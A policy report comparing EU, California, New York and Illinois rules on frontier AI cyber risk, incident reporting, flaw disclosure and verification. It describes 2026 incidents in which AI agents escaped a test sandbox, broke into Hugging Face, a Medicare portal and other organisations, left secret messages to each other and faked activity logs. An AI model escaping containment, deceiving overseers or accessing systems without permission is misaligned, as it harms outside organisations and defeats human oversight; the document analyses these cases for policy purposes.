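A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. This turns some voluntary promises into duties, since a company that breaks its framework can be fined. The company writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

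Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, so a promise made only in a voluntary policy is probably not enforceable under the framework clause. However, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

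"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to evaluate it does not count, so a developer can send a model to CAISI or UK AISI without publishing anything. But a trusted partner, such as a bank that receives a model to search its own software for flaws, is using the model rather than evaluating it. On that reading, the report is due when the first partner gets access, which may be weeks before the general release. Attackers could then read about the model at the same time as the first defenders receive it.

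Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. This is the only part of the law under which a government is likely to learn of a dangerous model before anyone outside the company can use it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only staff who specifically need the information may see them. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government but has no matching clause for these summaries. The office might therefore learn that a model can attack networks by itself but have no clear authority to tell CISA.

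The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company that can spend far more than that on a single training run would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation than about the fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. As first passed, the law would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps those fines at $1 million and $3 million. Its requirements for a framework, a transparency report and quarterly summaries closely follow California's, except that developers send these documents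 to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no express limit of this kind and may reach developers elsewhere.

The New York office has more freedom than its counterpart in California. Developers need its agreement to file on any schedule other than quarterly. It may share their summaries of internal risk with other government bodies, so it could warn CISA about a dangerous unreleased model without waiting for an incident. The office can also consider further reporting requirements through its own regulations, which might let it require fuller cyber test results without a new statute.

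From 1 January 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not describe the model's capabilities.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual audits by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

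An audit can show whether a company did the cyber tests its framework called for and reported them honestly. The auditor does not have to repeat the tests or judge whether the company chose the right ones, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the disclosure statement is due from that day. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement begins on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The clauses on transparency reports and quarterly summaries in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have no start date of their own, so they appear to apply from 2027. However, a transparency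 report must summarise assessments made under the framework, which Illinois won't require until 2028. A developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise until then, although most large developers will already have a framework for California.

| | EU: AI Act and code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
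| Who is covered | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California, for models with a link to New York | Same as California |
| Cyber risk | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks; no casualty or damage figure | Unsupervised attack by a model; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
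| Due before or at release | Notice of a large model; for signatories, a framework and Model Report | Transparency report | Transparency report; disclosure statement already on file | Transparency report; disclosure statement already on file |
| Published | Summaries, as necessary | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
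| Confidential | Full framework and Model Report | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk; unredacted audit report |
| Government recipient | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general for audit reports |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

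All four laws also require reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that range from one day to 15 days.

### A worked example

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU code trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its staff start using the model in December 2026. In a test, the model takes over a simulated company network without human help, as Mythos Preview did. The developer gives the model to American trusted partners on 1 February 2027 and releases it generally, including in New York, Illinois and the EU, on 1 March.

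Well before December, the developer would have known that its training run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It then had two weeks to make its first filing, a notice to the European Commission. It would not have mentioned the network attack in the notice, because it had not yet run the test. After notifying the Commission, the developer had four weeks to finalize its framework and another five business days to send the AI Office a copy, so the framework should have arrived before the end of 2026. An established signatory would normally have a framework on file already and would need to send only changes.

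California could be the first government to learn of the result. If the developer files its summaries at the end of each quarter, its December summary would reach the Office of Emergency Services around 31 December, a month before the partners get the model. But the summary has to cover only an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it could leave out the attack if the company tested the model's cyber skills only with outside customers in mind.

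On 1 January the developer must have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois. It must publish its transparency report for California by 1 February, when the partners start using the model. The same report would probably satisfy New York and Illinois, whose laws have nearly identical wording, but Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The report would have to summarise the cyber assessment and its result even if the developer concluded that the model posed no catastrophic risk. The laws don't set a minimum length, so one sentence on the simulated attack might be enough. The developer would send New York and Illinois their own confidential summaries of internal risk on the next quarterly date, probably at the end of March.

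The EU's Model Report is due on 1 March, the day of the general release. If the AI Office accepts an interim report, the full version can follow by 22 March. No government is entitled to the test scores, the test method or samples of what the model did until the full report is due.

No federal agency would be entitled to information about the model or access to it at any stage. CISA could read the transparency report when it became public on 1 February. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA could have had access to the model for up to 30 days before that date, but only if the developer had offered it.

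Small changes to the example would remove much of the required reporting. If the developer had revenue of only $300 million, the state laws would not require it to publish the cyber result. If it had declined to sign the code, as Meta did, it would still have to give the EU the early notice but could withhold its results until the Commission asked for them. If it kept the model within the United States, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, its Model Report would not be due, because it would not have put the model on the EU market.

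### China's checks before public release

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the abilities of the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. The Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

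The assessment mainly covers the content a model produces. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers were to test the model with banks of questions and check its answers against 31 listed risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial misconduct. They were also to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware, but the document set no test of that ability. A model could therefore pass the assessment without the regulator learning whether the model can break into a network. Chinese officials may find out in other ways, but these rules do not require the developer to tell them.

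### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to limit the effect of state AI laws. According to IAPP, it relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a law was invalid or persuade the state to drop it.

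The order has not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after it, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in May 2026. At the signing, the Illinois law's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Illinois lawmakers roughly estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up 40% of the US AI market. That share would give them something close to a national standard, since a developer would find it hard to write one safety report for California and a different one for Texas.

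Congress could override the state laws, and the effect would depend on what replaced them. One candidate is SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its point about enforcement is sound, because nobody outside the company checks the filings under SB 53. If Congress adopted California's terms and barred states from going further, Illinois could no longer require audits.

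Another proposal would extend the audits to the whole country. Two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, July 2026). The draft is an early text for comment and has no legal force. The American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews mandatory, has not become law either. Until Congress passes a law or a court rules against the states, developers have to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the other two state laws.

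The state laws allow for federal rules. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law was at least as strict on incident reports and required equivalent audits. California's statute does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for cyber capability in particular. If a developer gave the NSA early access under a contract that barred the developer from revealing the test results, it could argue that California had no right to them.

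## Reporting incidents and newly found software flaws

A capability report describes what a model can do, while an incident report describes something it has already done, such as breaking into a company's network. A developer can schedule a capability report around a release, but it can't choose when an incident happens, and somebody else may notice the incident first. An agency can use a capability report to prepare for a class of attacks, while an organisation that a model has broken into needs an incident report that identifies which of its systems to check.

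The narrower purpose of a flaw report is to tell a software maker about a weakness in its product. A single event can call for several kinds of report. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into another company's systems. That company needed to know about the break-in, and the maker of the flawed software needed to know about the flaw. The escape was also new evidence of what the models could do.

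### What counts as an incident

A company that has signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident even if it isn't certain that its model was the cause. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the time allowed for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model has caused the harm or is "reasonably suspected to have caused" it.

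The time limit for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, it is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment is a separate category. No limit is longer than 15 days.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires the report to include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. For a model that can hack, the five-day category matters most because it doesn't depend on a death or a minimum loss, though the company still has to judge whether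 a breach was "serious".

California's term is "critical safety incident". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
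4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that could break into well-defended networks, the first category would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The second category uses the law's high threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

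A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report requires much less detail than the EU's. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by a model could report the incident itself.

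The office must consider trade secrets and security risks when it passes a report to the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish an annual summary without company names starting in January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition almost word for word but allows much less time for reporting. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from postponing its report by extending its investigation. The 24-hour rule is the same as California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the breaches of 2026.

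### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, at least three developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Most of them made these disclosures after OpenAI's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face became public.

| Developer and target | Event | Developer knew | Told a government | Made public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
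| OpenAI: German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Reuters |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September, Australian time | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | By 21 July | Date unclear; OpenAI says it contacted authorities | 16 July, and 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Meta: outside organisations | Unclear | By September | Unclear | By September | Meta |
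| Anthropic: fourth incident | Unclear | By September | Unclear | September | Anthropic |

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls the July attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish by themselves. However, it was not the first such case to happen. By 11 July, OpenAI's agents had already hijacked a German website and entered the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models had begun breaching outside organisations. An official relying on public information in early July would have thought that such events had never occurred.

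To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

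Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and announced the breach on 16 July, before the public knew whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents were responsible and promised a technical report. A week later Reuters reported, in a story listed by the AI Incident Database, that the attack had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI said outside advisers were helping it check the effects on other third parties. The first public notices therefore understated how many organisations the attack had reached.

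It is hard to say when OpenAI discovered the problem. It had connected its models to the attack by 21 July, but Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" could start at either point, depending on whether the company has to recognise that the activity amounts to an incident. New York's wording deals with this better than California's because it depends on when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

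Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches on 30 July. They took place during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April and involved three models, including Mythos 5, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Mission Local mentions the Anthropic and Meta cases as further examples of models reaching the production systems of outside organisations, meaning the systems those organisations rely on for their real work.

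In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had disclosed models escaping containment, and that the others' silence did not prove they had no such cases. Meta's later disclosure supports the point. The number of breaches a company publishes depends partly on how hard it has looked and how much it is willing to admit. OpenAI has published the most, but it has also run an unusually large search of its own records.

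### Whether any law required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face breach against the incident definition shared by California, New York and Illinois. Nobody died or was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth, deception, needs closer examination because it has several conditions.

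The models must have deceived OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. This was unclear when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, since the models might simply have used every available means to finish their task. Stronger evidence came later, when an independent investigation by METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead whoever reads them.

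The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion for such evaluations probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and had no plan to find out whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the statute is narrower.

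Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The harm at Hugging Face fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. However, the law counts unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the models did both. The condition concerns the evidence an incident provides about future risk, which can be strong even when the attack is small. OpenAI could reasonably have filed a report under this clause, although a court might not have agreed that it had to.

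California's officials took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings on the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

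Limiting the number of reports is sensible, since trivial ones could overwhelm a small office, but it doesn't justify leaving out an autonomous attack on another company. Arnold and Llerena note that officials often need more information to tell whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident reveals a greater danger. Requiring a report only after the company has settled those questions defeats part of the purpose of reporting. They propose lower thresholds for brief reports and stricter ones for reports that take more work. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and the details once the incident was under control.

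Even a report under the existing law would have left most of officials' questions unanswered, because the short and plain statement in such a report need not cover how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen warning signs before.

The EU's five-day category fits the attack much better, because a break-in at a large AI platform looks like a serious cybersecurity breach whatever it cost. If OpenAI first connected its models to the attack on 21 July, it would have had until 26 July to tell the AI Office. However, the Act applies to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had gone on general release two days before the attack, but another was still unreleased, and OpenAI might have argued that the rules did not cover it. Incident reports are confidential, so the public would not normally learn whether the company had filed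 one.

The other cases lead to similar results:

- **The Medicare portal.** OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal records, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived the company. California and New York would not require a report. The EU's category might cover the breach if officials considered it serious, but the agent ran on an unreleased model and the target was in Australia.
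- **The German website.** Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it. The EU's category is a closer match, because the agents hijacked a site in a member state. In May, though, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.
- **Anthropic's incidents.** These did not qualify under SB 53 either, according to Mission Local. Breaches of several real organisations could be serious enough for the EU's five-day limit, and Anthropic has signed the code.
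- **Meta's incidents.** The California result is the same. Meta has not signed the code and isn't bound by its deadlines, although the AI Act itself requires the company to report serious incidents.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill. In August 2026, about a month after the breach, the company publicly asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, as Fortune (2026) and Mission Local reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack, which could still give the state information that its reporting law did not require.

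### The notice to Australia

The Medicare case has the best public timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, and nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed.

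OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, which was at least 29 days after it knew and 83 days after the event. (The figure comes to 84 if the count starts from the American date, 18 June, and ends on the Australian one.)

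The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". OpenAI also disclosed that its model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, and it offered a briefing. But outside researchers use such inboxes to report flaws they have noticed, so a message framed that way could easily look routine. Services Australia first saw the email during a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. Its staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real, and confirmed it on 15 September.

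The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email. The government was responsible for part of that delay, but a call to the coordinator would probably have avoided most of it, and OpenAI had already had four weeks to find out whom to call. By then, government staff were worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in late September.

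A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the wait. If Australia had applied the time limits used elsewhere, notice of the breach discovered on 12 August would have been due on 15 August under New York's limit, 17 August under the EU's five-day limit and 27 August under California's. Even California's limit would have brought the notice forward by two weeks. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach would have required better monitoring by either side.

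### The hearing of 6 October

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI after Sam Altman declined to attend. Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable".

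Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Early reports can be wrong, and false alarms do harm. But OpenAI didn't need a full account to tell Services Australia which server to examine, and the agency held records that might have helped establish the facts. Kwon accepted that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

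Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. It was spending over $500,000 a day using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. Kwon said OpenAI had found no Australian cases beyond those already public.

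He also said the company had introduced new measures, including immediate notice to affected parties and regular updates. Immediate notice is a much firmer standard than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it is still just a commitment, and it applies only once OpenAI recognises that a breach has occurred.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected any. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

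The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. It was also examining whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. By December, Information Age expected dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If the drafters use California's definition, the new law would probably not cover the breach that prompted it, because nobody was hurt. A law that required developers to report unauthorised access to a real system would cover it.

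### Flaws that models find

When a model finds a flaw in someone else's software, no law described so far requires the model's developer to tell the software's maker. Security researchers have long handled such flaws through a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder checks that the flaw is real and reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer then writes a fix, and users install it. The finder publishes the details after that, or when an agreed deadline runs out, whichever comes first. The deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who might otherwise ignore the report.

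When Mythos Preview found flaws in other people's software, Anthropic told the maintainers before publishing details. Partners in Project Glasswing could also use the model on their own software and start repairing any flaws it found at once.

This sequence had no set step for informing governments. Anthropic was briefing US officials on the model's abilities at the time, but such a briefing doesn't include a list of every product in which the model has found a flaw. There is good reason to limit who sees that list, because each additional recipient increases the risk that an unrepaired flaw will leak, and most officials could do nothing about the flaw until the maintainer had a patch.

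The practice of reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers and publishing it after a deadline developed around human researchers, who find flaws slowly. Mythos Preview found them much faster than maintainers, many of them volunteers, could repair them. If a maintainer can't repair a flaw within Anthropic's 135-day limit, the company must either publish it and expose users to attack or break its promise to publish. Several developers with similar models could also report the same flaw to a maintainer, each with its own deadline.

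### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 was meant to deal with this volume. Section 2(d), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for flaws so that organisations did not duplicate work. It would also find and validate flaws itself, and help decide which to repair first. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

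The White House launched the initiative under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it would coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them. The administration had not yet said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Anthropic was expected to take part.

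ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a software system that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with the makers of the affected software. A developer that uses Gold Eagle therefore tells the government about a flaw early in the process, and CISA can then coordinate the repair with the maker. CISA presents the system as an additional channel, so developers can still report flaws directly to the software's maintainer.

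Sorting reports should help, because duplicates and false alarms waste the time of the few people able to write a fix. It does less for the later stages, because a better list of what to patch doesn't give a hospital the staff to install updates. The experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

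A central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for spies and criminals. Companies may worry about the NSA's involvement in particular. The agency defends American systems, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, and unknown flaws can be very useful for that. The order doesn't explain how officials would resolve a conflict between those two jobs.

The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted at the launch that the main federal legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. A company without them might reasonably hesitate to report a flaw in its own network.

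Gold Eagle is separate from the review of new models under section 3 of the order. The Next Web calls the review framework Gold Eagle's "companion piece", since Gold Eagle is for finding vulnerabilities and the framework is for deciding which models the government should examine before release. A developer could send Gold Eagle a large batch of flaws without disclosing how its model found them or what else the model could do. Officials might guess from the batch that the model was powerful, but they would not have its test results.

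### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects data by scrambling it with a mathematical procedure that is very hard to reverse without a key. Late in 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of those procedures. Unlike a bug in one program, such a weakness can affect products from thousands of companies, and there may be no single maintainer to notify.

There were at least two discoveries, and they followed different routes. Anthropic published the first on 30 November. The Russian magazine Profile's *В Белом доме призвали ускорить переход на постквантовую криптографию после открытий ИИ-компаний* describes four mathematical papers that Anthropic prepared with experimental Claude models. The main result is a theoretical method for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. The method concerns the mathematics behind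 ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. A group of independent cryptographers concluded that the method doesn't break the standards in use but lowers long-term confidence in some of the mathematics behind them.

The second discovery is still secret. On 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, and it told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger standards immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published and declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a story from The Wall Street Journal.

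The companies that made the secret discovery told the government privately before the public heard of it, and officials then assessed the danger with them. In a joint statement published the same Wednesday, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director concluded that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) summarises the statement, which did not name the affected systems or set a timetable for upgrades.

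Some companies that run large parts of the internet received more detail. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, said his firm had attended a closed briefing on "serious things" that he could not fully disclose. According to Profile, he advised people to assume that every system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods, is affected. It is unclear whether the government or an AI company gave the briefing, and his advice is not evidence that anyone has broken either method.

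In a joint statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others backed the U.S. government's call to upgrade encryption systems. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) called the statement rare. The White House repeated the agencies' assessment of the threat after its accord meeting on 3 December, CNA reported.

The call for urgent upgrades is compatible with the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it years later, once they can break the encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this practice "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A weakness that nobody can exploit today may therefore endanger a secret that has to last for ten years. Upgrades to the standards also take a long time, because organisations have to replace hardware as well as software.

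Telling the government first made more sense here than it would for a flaw in a web browser. The NSA and NIST influence which encryption methods agencies and companies use, and they can start an upgrade without revealing the weakness. But most other users have to act on a warning they can't evaluate, and foreign governments may have learned of the problem only when everyone else did.

The companies volunteered this disclosure. None of the incident definitions in the EU, California or New York clearly required it, because no model is known to have used the weaknesses against anyone. It also gave officials unusually direct evidence of capability, since a model that helps find a new weakness in encryption has shown an ability that no standard test would have detected in advance.

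## What outsiders can verify

The public knows about the secret encryption weaknesses only because the NSA chose to announce them. Nobody outside the companies and the government can check who reported the weaknesses, when they reported them, or whether officials were right to see no immediate threat. Most disclosures about cyberattack capability are equally hard to check, though a few have enough public evidence for outsiders to test them.

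### Five levels of evidence

Suppose a developer has promised to let a government test each new model before release. Someone who wants to know whether the company kept its word might have five levels of evidence:

1. The developer says so. Google, for example, said on 21 July 2026 that it had given the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A company that lies risks exposure, but it can choose which tests to mention.
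2. The government confirms it. An outright invention then becomes unlikely, although officials may also want their own arrangement to look successful.
3. The agreement's text is public. Readers can see what the developer owes and by when, so they can recognise a breach.
4. The government publishes results. A report on a named model shows that testers had the model and what they found.
5. An independent party checks them. Someone who answers to neither the developer nor the government repeats the test or inspects the records.

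An arrangement can meet a later level without meeting an earlier one. For instance, anyone can read Executive Order 14409, but no published result shows how officials have applied it to a particular model. A promise is publicly verifiable if outsiders can check it using public documents, which requires both its terms and some record of what happened to be public.

| Arrangement | Developer says so | Government confirms | Text is public | Government publishes results | Independent check |
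|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Yes, in system cards and risk reports | Rarely | Yes | No | Partial: outside reviewers and scoring studies |
| CAISI testing agreements | For some models | Mostly as a total | Announcements only | Halted in June 2026, with one exception | None known |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | For some models | Only that the framework exists | Order yes, framework no | No; the benchmark is classified | None |
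| UK AISI testing | For some models | Yes, for the tests it publishes | Mostly announcements | Yes, selected results | Partial: outside testers publish comparable scores |
| EU code of practice | Public summaries, as necessary | List of signatories | Yes | No; reports are confidential | None that the public can see |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in transparency reports | Only if officials choose to comment | Yes | Yearly incident summary without names, from January 2027 | None required |
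| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, in transparency reports | Only if officials choose to comment | Yes | None on model tests | Yearly audit from 2028, with a public summary |
| White House accord | Announcements due by 31 December 2026 | Statements after meetings | Milestones | None scheduled | Outside auditor; findings need not be public |

Two cases outside the table were easier to check. When Australia released its emails about the Medicare breach, journalists could count the days between OpenAI's discovery and its notice. No agreement had set a deadline, but readers could still judge the delay. Anthropic's cryptographic hashes of unpublished flaw reports allow a stronger check, because anyone can compare each report with its hash once the company releases the report. A match doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic told the software's maintainers about it.

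### CAISI's missing reports

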